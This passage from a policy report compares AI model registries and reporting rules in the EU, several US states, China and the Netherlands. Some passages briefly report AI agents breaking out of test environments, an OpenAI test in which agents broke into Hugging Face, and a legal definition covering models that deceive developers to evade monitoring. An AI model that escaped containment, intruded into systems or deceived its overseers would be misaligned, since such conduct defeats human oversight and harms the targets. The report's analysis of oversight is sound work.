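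| Total parameters | 2.0 × 10^11 | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | not shown |
| Training time | 70 calendar days; 7 × 10^5 H100 days | 1 to 3 months | not shown |
| Training data | 2.0 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | not shown |
| Energy used in training | 1.2 × 10^4 MWh | 1.2 × 10^4 MWh | not shown |
| Compute to generate 100,000 tokens | 4.0 × 10^16 FLOP | 4.0 × 10^16 FLOP | not shown |
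| Types and sources of data | shown | shown | shown |

The form has eight ranges for model size, from under 500 million parameters to over 1 trillion, with divisions at 5, 15, 50, 100 and 500 billion. The four ranges for training time are less than one month, one to three months, three to six months, and more than six months.

The AI Office's column has enough information to check a compute figure. For the invented model, the parameter method and the hardware method both give 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The form asks for chip-days, which the 2024 proposal left out, and requires the developer to explain which period the training time covers. It has no box for utilisation, although a developer could give it in the entry on how it measured compute.

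The check is less reliable for other models. The form asks for total rather than active parameters, and for dataset size rather than the number of tokens processed, and either can make the parameter method's estimate badly wrong. The form also requires only one significant figure for chip-days, so a run of 1.4 million chip-days could appear as 1 million, nearly 30% too low.

National authorities are told a model's training compute only to its order of magnitude, and the form includes no rounding instructions. If developers drop the leading digits, "10^25" covers everything from 1.0 to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If they round to the nearest power of ten, it also covers some models below the threshold. A national official might then not be able to tell from the form whether a model is presumed to have systemic risk, which the Commission's list should make clear.

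Energy figures are hard to compare between companies because, as Bertuzzi reported, the Commission has postponed the official method for estimating energy use. Until there is one, developers choose their own method and describe it. The table's figure of 12,000 megawatt-hours covers only the chips, at Nvidia's rated 700 watts each, and a developer that included cooling would report more for the same run. A developer that rents its chips and lacks the information to make an estimate may enter "N/A", as long as it states what information is missing.

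The entry for generating text covers computation at the time of use. The developer picks a task, such as writing 100,000 tokens, and reports how many operations it takes. This shows the computation per token but not how many reasoning tokens the model generates before it answers.

Two shorter entries would help officials trace a model. One is for evidence of authenticity, such as a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Officials could use it to confirm that a copy found on a company's server is the documented model. The other lists any general-purpose models that the developer modified to make this one, but only if they had already been on the market, so an internal research model would not appear.

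### The public summary of training content

Article 53 also requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train their models. The requirement applies to all general-purpose models, including open-source ones, and developers must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The summary's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest find out whether a developer used their material.

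The summary is almost useless as a guide to a model's scale. Developers report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, is in the same top band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The invented model would also be in that band. The template does not include compute, training time or the number of parameters.

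The information about sources is more useful. Developers report whether they used public datasets, licensed data, their own web crawls, synthetic data or their users' data. OpenAI and Meta both said they used user data, for example, while Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, used none. Nobody outside the companies checks these answers, and a developer that took 1% of its data from a source ticks the same box as one that took 90%.

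The EU keeps no central collection of summaries, so each developer chooses where to post its own. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, is the closest thing to one. Some of the same researchers looked for summaries in March 2026 and found none from the leading developers, although the duty to publish them had applied since August 2025 (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*). The Commission could not yet impose fines at the time of that search.

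By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained that power, the laboratory had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December it had found 80 and counted 46 missing. Developers are publishing more summaries, but the share of models that have one has barely changed, from 66% to 63%. Both counts of missing summaries are preliminary, because one summary can cover several versions of a model and the researchers may not have found every document.

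The summaries they did find were hard to locate. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Many summaries were also vague. Developers named Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages, without giving the version they had used. As of August, none had listed the websites in the archive, although the template calls for them.

The laboratory grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. Pleias, a small developer of open models, received A+ for both, and Apertus received an A and an A+. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored higher than C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. The grades are the researchers' own judgement of what the law requires, and the AI Office may be more lenient. But the high marks for small teams make it hard to argue that the template is too burdensome for the largest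 companies.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had already written to more than 30 companies. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published that weekend.

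Sources also disagree about how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received questions about copyright and training data alone. Virkkunen's figures were about 20 companies for those questions and about ten for the questions on safety, so "more than 30" is probably the total. The Commission's statement of 1 September, reported in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), also fits this reading because it gave one overall figure for both subjects.

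According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had not published a detailed summary and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. These companies had to explain how they complied with copyright law and supply the missing summaries. In the safety requests, the AI Office asked how developers protected their models, used independent evaluators and monitored a model once it was on sale. It also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

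Although the letters were headed "Simple request for information", the European Commission's *Article 91* requires developers of general-purpose models to supply what the Commission asks for. Mondaq puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, companies do not have to answer a "simple" request.

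The Commission did not at first name any recipients. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The requests may have led more Chinese developers to publish summaries. In early August the Dublin researchers could find a summary from only one, MiniMax, but by December they had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Developers who release new models have to publish summaries anyway, so the timing does not prove that the requests were the cause.

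On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments, asking how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies did report incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A registry could not have supplied facts that the developers lacked, but a list of each company's models and their recorded incidents would have partly answered the question of which models were involved, without the AI Office having to ask.

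As of that meeting, the AI Office was still analysing the first replies, and Virkkunen described a formal investigation as a possible later step. Officials can also learn of problems from outsiders through a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, all of which the AI Office has opened. The last could be especially useful, because a customer that never receives its part of the documentation form will know long before the AI Office asks about it.

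### The database of high-risk systems

The EU is also building a database of high-risk AI systems. It covers finished products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education, biometric identification and border control, regardless of how much compute went into them. Providers must register a system before putting it on the market. Most entries will be public, but the Act reserves a restricted section for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control.

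Registration was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026, together with the other high-risk rules. Six days earlier, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes. The rules for sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The rules were delayed because technical standards and other support for companies were not ready. In proposing the amendments, the European Commission also sought to reduce the registration burden for systems that operate in a sensitive field but perform only minor tasks.

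Once running, the database will be only loosely connected to the information on models. Suppose a recruitment tool built on the invented model rejects applicants unlawfully. A national authority could look up the tool and find its provider and intended purpose. But the database's fields, listed in Annex VIII, do not include the general-purpose model a system uses. The authority would have to get that from the tool's provider and then ask the AI Office to request the model's documentation from the developer. It would eventually learn that the model had between 100 and 500 billion parameters and was trained with about 10^25 FLOP.

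## The United States: a withdrawn federal duty and new state registries

President Biden created a federal reporting duty for large training runs by executive order in October 2023, before the EU had one, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. States have since set their own rules. California has required the largest developers to publish safety documents since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will require them to register from 1 January 2027. All three states use the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as Biden's order, but none requires developers to report how much compute they used.

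### The federal duty, 2023 to 2025

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from two groups. Companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general models that could threaten national security had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training run and the parameters from theft, and how their models had performed in red-teaming. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

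The Secretary was supposed to define these models and clusters precisely and update the definitions regularly. Until then, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or with more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

The order was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. On 11 September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on models above 10^26 FLOP and on large clusters, including their plans for the next six months. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm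 Akin, describes how a company would first notify the bureau that it had crossed a threshold, and the bureau would then send it questions. The answers would have covered development work, cybersecurity and red-teaming results, according to WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024).

The bureau set the threshold for clusters at 10^20 FLOP per second, the combined peak speed of about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with connections between machines of at least 300 gigabits per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Under this requirement, which has no equivalent in state law, the bureau would have known about every American-owned cluster that could train a reportable model in a month, even if its owner had announced no plan to do so.

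Even the federal duty did not clearly cover a model's training compute. The order's list of topics included training plans, security and test results, but the only amount of computing power it listed was the cluster's. Under the proposed rule, a notification would have shown that a training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but not by how much. The bureau could have asked for the total in its follow-up questions.

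It is unclear what the government collected. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to make developers report, and the bureau ran a pilot survey before it proposed the quarterly rule. The government has not published any of the reports or the number of companies that filed, so researchers and state regulators have not benefited from any compute figures officials may have received.

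Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the bureau never finalized its proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the later Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands voluntary oversight of them for national security. The order does not require licensing or approval before release. Officials may get early access to a powerful model through voluntary oversight, but they cannot get a complete list because developers can decline to take part.

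### California: public reports and a confidential portal

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it requires certain developers to publish how they manage risk and to report safety incidents. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and a large frontier developer also meets the law's $500 million revenue test.

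A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. When any frontier developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially changed one, it must publish a transparency report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by another law firm, finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so the New York text gives the fields for both:

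- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put this in the system card that most of them already publish. They may remove trade secrets and security details, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

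These reports contain much less information than the entries McKernon and colleagues proposed. They omit training compute, number of parameters, training time and amount of data. They also omit whether anyone can download the parameters, which developers could report with a yes or no.

Developers send other information to the state in confidence. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page from Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, links to a portal for two kinds of report. Developers and members of the public use it to report critical safety incidents, which developers must do within 15 days. Large developers also use it every three months to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They may follow another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing.

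The internal-use summaries are the most original part of the law because they cover models that the public may never see. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that laboratories sometimes run such models with fewer safeguards than their public products have. OpenAI did this in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, when it switched off the safeguards that normally block risky cyber activity.

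The words "any assessment" limit what officials will learn, because the clause requires a developer to summarise the assessments it has made but not to make any. The duty to assess comes from the framework, which the developer writes and which must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use. The clause also does not require a developer to name its internal models or state their size, so an official could receive four summaries a year without knowing how many models they cover.

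The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish, and must report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

California does not register AI companies. A company that estimates its newest model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP has no duty to report the model or the estimate to the state, and officials have no list of covered companies to compare with outside evidence. Before Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, no state filing would have shown that the law's model-by-model duties did not apply to most of that year's Claude models.

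### New York: a register of companies

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

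The rewriting brought the Act close to SB 53 and removed two provisions that would have mattered for a registry. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the earlier text also covered a smaller model if its developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from a frontier model. This would have covered some capable student models that a compute threshold misses. The earlier text also required an annual independent audit. The final Act bases coverage only on the developer's own training compute and revenue, and it requires no audit.

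Section 1428 of the amended Act, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. California has no such requirement. Hadfield had found no AI registration regime in the country as of February 2026, so New York's may be the first.

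The statement must identify:

- the developer and every name it does business under
- its main address and each office in New York State
- its owners
- three contact people, who answer questions from the government

Ownership is the most detailed item. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so one without an owner of that size would have nobody to list. McKernon and colleagues had made foreign ownership an optional field, whereas New York requires private companies to disclose their owners but nothing about their models.

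The section does not require a developer to give the names of its models, how many it has, or their training compute, size or release dates. Models affect the statement only through the renewal rule, which requires the developer to renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". An official who received a renewal after a transfer could not tell from the earlier statement which model had been transferred, because the developer never had to list it. The section also calls the registrant "such owner", a term it does not otherwise use for developers, which suggests that the drafters may have adapted the section from a law about registering property.

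Suppose a private company with $2 billion in revenue has four models and a New York office where its staff use all the finished ones. The table shows what the Act would reveal about each model.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | What the state receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on sale | 2 × 10^26 | Nothing routine about this model | Transparency report |
| Internal research model | 4 × 10^26 | Summary of any assessment of internal-use risk | Nothing |
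| Successor in training | 6 × 10^26 planned | Nothing until staff use it | Nothing |
| Smaller model on sale | 6 × 10^25 | Nothing | Nothing |

The disclosure statement would add the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts to the state's records, and the company would appear on a public list. Nobody outside the company would receive any of the four compute figures under the Act. In the EU, the company would have to notify the European Commission of its compute estimate for at least the two models on sale, if it offered them there.

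The state could fill this gap without a new statute. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the Act has a separate section on rulemaking, so the office could try to require a list of models with the compute and release status of each. A developer might argue that the four items in the law are the complete list, but the drafters are unlikely to have given the office power over the contents if it could never ask for anything else. Even a list of model names alone would let officials connect incident reports to models, which the present form does not allow.

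### The portal and the penalties

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, runs the register. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to register. The portal will also take incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the public can report suspected incidents to DIGIT.

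DIGIT is small so far. Its deputy director for the RAISE Act, Marc Gilman, was the office's first full-time hire, according to a September report by the local radio station WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Financial services staff with technology and cybersecurity experience were already working on the law, and the state planned to recruit more. The state budget provides $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in grants and capital, will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks.

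Registered companies pay DIGIT's running costs in "pro rata shares", but the Act does not specify whether the department divides the costs equally or by company size. If eight companies shared $10.4 million equally, each would owe $1.3 million. The fees give DIGIT income that does not depend entirely on the annual budget, and they give registered companies a reason to point out competitors that have not registered.

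The penalty for failing to file, or for failing to correct false information, is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue that brings a company under the section. The office can also collect any unpaid share of the costs, so a company would not save money by staying off the register. National Law Review, a legal news service, treats the daily penalty as separate from the attorney general's power to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those larger penalties apply when a large developer fails to send a document that the Act requires, which seems to include a disclosure statement. A spokeswoman for the state would not explain how it plans to act against companies that do not register.

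The penalty matters less if the public list pressures companies to file. DIGIT must publish the names of the companies that have filed, and so few companies have both a frontier model and $500 million in revenue that a journalist could spot an absence in minutes. Attorney General Letitia James also announced a unit on 17 November to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The list is less useful for checking companies near the compute threshold, because a missing name could mean that the company broke the law or that it never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and the public has no figure to tell which.

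Smaller developers do not register. A laboratory with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the state will not have the laboratory's name or a contact there.

### Internal use and incidents

New York's rules on internal use are slightly stricter than California's, because a large developer needs DIGIT's agreement to submit summaries on a schedule other than every three months. According to National Law Review, the department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so the summaries for the first three months of 2027 should arrive by 30 April. But the Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a research model used only by staff in California.

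Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The model's name is not required, so officials may have to ask for it even after an incident.

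The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines using a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The remaining case is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce the deception.

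The Hugging Face break-in would be hard to classify under this definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the developer would have to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI as the last clause describes. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks the 10^26 threshold kept the incident outside regulation anyway. The narrow definition may spare officials many minor reports, but someone could copy a frontier model's parameters without the state learning of it for months, or at all.

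The reports DIGIT receives stay confidential, though it may pass them to other government bodies. From 2028 it will publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information on incidents. Narayan proposes that New York share the confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would not need new legislation. This would help states without AI laws most, but they would still lack a list of models to show them which report applied to a product their agencies had bought.

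### Illinois: a second register, and auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted on 6 July 2026, has a registration section almost identical to New York's. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file their names, addresses, owners and contacts with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the costs. Those that do not file face the same $1,000-a-day penalty as in New York. The agency will publish a list of the companies. The Illinois rules differ mainly in requiring renewal every year instead of every two years. A developer active in both states will therefore file nearly the same information twice, and neither filing will include the names of its models.

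Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's main section. That section covers the safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements about risk.

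The auditor must have relevant technical expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report describes any material departures from the rules, the developer's internal controls, the audit method and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

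The developer pays the auditor, and the auditor will want the company's business again next year. This resembles the problem with credit-rating agencies, which McKernon and colleagues cited as a warning. The ban on conditional fees does not remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer. Publication partly offsets that incentive, because other experts can criticise a careless report.

On request, the developer must let the emergency management agency and the attorney general see the audit report "with redactions", so state officials may know less about a company than the auditor it chose. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to obtain them sometimes, for example in a lawsuit.

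The audit could also be the first time an outsider sees compute records under a state law. To decide whether a developer published a transparency report for each frontier model, an auditor needs to know which models used more than 10^26 FLOP, and could reasonably ask to see the calculation. The law does not require the auditor to check the calculation or publish the result, and a company that decides it has no frontier model would not hire an auditor.

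### The threshold and the missing figure

In every one of the state laws, training compute decides who is covered and then drops out of view.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Does the developer file the model's compute? | Is the figure public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order and the proposed federal rule | 10^26, and 10^23 for biological models in the order | Not named, but officials could have asked | No |
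| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | No, unless DIGIT adds it to the form | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | No, but an auditor may see it | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes, in the notice to the Commission | No |

The European Commission is entitled to compute estimates for American models, but the companies have no general duty to give those estimates to any American government. Developers can publish them voluntarily, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, but most leading developers do not.

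Leaving compute figures out of state filings is defensible on practical grounds. Legislators wanted safety documents and incident reports, and companies would fight hard to keep their compute figures secret. But the omission makes it difficult to check which models the law covers. An attorney general who suspected that a company had wrongly excluded a model would have to start an investigation to get a number that an ordinary filing could have supplied. National Law Review advises developers to prepare a memorandum that records their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their links to New York. The state could sensibly require this memorandum, which would be almost no burden for a careful company, but the Act does not.

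### Congress and the override of state law

A federal statute could replace these state laws, and the main political dispute is whether it should. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Mondaq reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the three laws remain in place unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

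The bills in Congress differ greatly in what they would require. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme before release and provide information on request. These requirements are closer to licensing than to a registry. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's daily penalty for failing to register. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which David Sacks attacked in October 2026 over its effect on smaller companies. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

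The state laws also allow for federal rules. New York's office may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this route would still have to register, publish its documents, and send New York a copy of each report. Illinois goes further and lets a developer satisfy the state Act through an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. A federal law limited to incident reports would therefore leave both registers in place, unless Congress expressly overrode them.

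## What registries already in operation have achieved

The American state registers start in January 2027 and the EU has not yet published its list of models, so evidence on how registries perform must come from elsewhere. China has required companies to file their algorithms with the government since 2022. Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in an online register, mostly by choice. The fullest evidence comes from medicine, because American law requires the organisers of many clinical trials to post their results in a public database, and researchers have counted how many comply.

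### Who has to file in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, enforces three sets of rules that lead to a filing. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the first two. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover software that generates content, personalises a feed, ranks items, filters search results or makes scheduling decisions. The rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover synthetic text, voices, music, images and virtual people. The third, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), has applied since August 2023 to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China.

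Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file, whatever the size of the model behind them. A company offering a chatbot must file its algorithm with the central regulator and its generative AI service with a provincial office, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Under the deep-synthesis rules, the company that runs an app and the company that supplies its technology must each file, according to Han Kun (2023).

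The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. An internal research model would therefore not be registered, and it would also be left out under the 2024 registry design by McKernon and colleagues.

### What a filing contains

According to Convergence Analysis, the basic contents of an algorithm filing are the provider's name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and a self-assessment report. Companies submit the filing through a website and must also file any later changes and cancellations. The basic contents do not include compute or model size.

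The regulator publishes only part of what it receives. Its fourth list of deep-synthesis algorithms, which ChinaZ's *网信办发布第四批深度合成服务算法备案信息* reproduces, has columns for the algorithm's name, the company, whether the company runs the service or supplies the technology, the product, the main purpose and a filing number. The companies range from Vivo to a small web studio in Dingzhou. One row describes a tool that erases handwriting from scanned documents. Another describes the large language model behind the assistant on Vivo's phones, which can translate, summarise and write code. The purpose column shows that Vivo's model does more, but the list doesn't show that it took far more computation to train.

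The lists of generative AI services contain even less. The first, from April 2024, gave each model's name, the company, its territory and a registration number, according to DataGuidance's *China: CAC announces the release of registered information* (2024). None of these lists include the companies' self-assessments.

### Filing as permission to launch

China's algorithm rules formally let a company launch first and file within ten days, but for generative AI, filing works more like a licence. On 8 July 2026 Apple completed the filing for its AI features on iPhones sold in China, and etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) presents this as a sign that the features would soon go live. On 29 September the industry ministry added the filing numbers of Apple Intelligence and two Alibaba models to its records for several iPhones. It did not change the records of the iPhone 15 and 15 Plus, which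 cannot run Apple Intelligence.

Officials also act against companies that do not file. A national campaign against AI misuse in 2025 targeted unfiled models early on, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In the same stage, officials reviewed how companies managed training data, kept content within the rules, labelled synthetic material and protected minors. Shanghai's internet office had 15 platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, remove unfiled AI products and tools for cloning faces and voices without consent. By June 2025 the platforms had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents. That total also covers other offences, so it doesn't show how many companies had failed to file. The regulator can also ask other bodies to use "technical measures" against a service that breaks the 2023 measures, according to Zhang (2023), *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*.

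A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed only has to register the app with its local internet office, rather than go through the national procedure. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* adds that products already on sale must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

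### The size of the Chinese registry

The figures below come from the regulator. The early ones are in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), the totals for the end of 2025 are in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest are in ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

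| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | no figure |
| August 2024 | 188 | no figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local registrations more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, while national filings grew by about two thirds, so much of the growth came from new products built on models officials already had on file. According to ABC Color, the totals count neither models nor companies. They also don't show how many very large models there are. Epoch AI knew of only a few dozen worldwide in mid-2025, so the great majority of Chinese entries must describe smaller models or different services that share a large one.

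### Control of opinion, or knowledge of the industry

Convergence Analysis sees China's registry mainly as a tool for aligning algorithms with the political and social aims of the Chinese Communist Party. The legal test supports this view, because whether a provider must file depends on its service's influence over public opinion. ABC Color reports that providers must also respect "core socialist values" and avoid content that the authorities prohibit. A regulator worried mainly about bioweapons or escaped models would have written a different test and wanted to know about models that are never released to the public.

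The filings could also teach officials how the industry works. The regulator has extended its registry one technology at a time. Companies that file under the deep-synthesis rules follow the procedure from the recommendation rules, so officials did not have to start again when chatbots arrived. Officials have also received self-assessments from hundreds of companies, which should help them write the next rule. This evidence is indirect, because outsiders cannot see the self-assessments or judge what officials have learned from them. Both readings could be true, since officials who want to control what chatbots say about politics need to know which chatbots exist.

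China has built a chain of identifiers linking products to models, which McKernon and colleagues only imagined. An official who receives a complaint about an iPhone feature can find the filing numbers of the models on that phone, and an app that calls another company's model has its own local registration. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems lacks such a link. But China's published entries don't include compute or size, so an official who found a dangerous ability in one model could not use them to identify others of similar scale.

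### The Dutch register of government algorithms

The Netherlands created its Algorithm Register after the childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud and algorithms played a central role in selecting them. The register covers software that public bodies use, from fraud checks to parking enforcement. It aims to make those bodies accountable to citizens, so its main similarity to an AI model registry is the practical problem of getting organisations to fill it in.

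In October 2024 the Dutch audit office made its own inventory of the AI systems in central government and compared it with the register. It found 167 experimental systems and 120 in regular use, but the register listed only 5% of the government's systems (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The gap could be measured only because the audit office had made a separate count. Ewout Irrgang of the audit office saw a tendency to avoid classifying systems as risky, because that label would bring them under the strict EU rules.

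In June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* showed 513 affiliated organisations and 1,450 algorithm descriptions from all levels of government, up from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025. Only 41 of the 1,450, fewer than 3%, described high-risk AI systems. Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, while nearly 150 of the 342 municipalities had none. Just two of the 25 regional public health services had published anything. A small municipality may have no algorithm worth describing, but the register does not show whether a missing entry means that or a failure to report.

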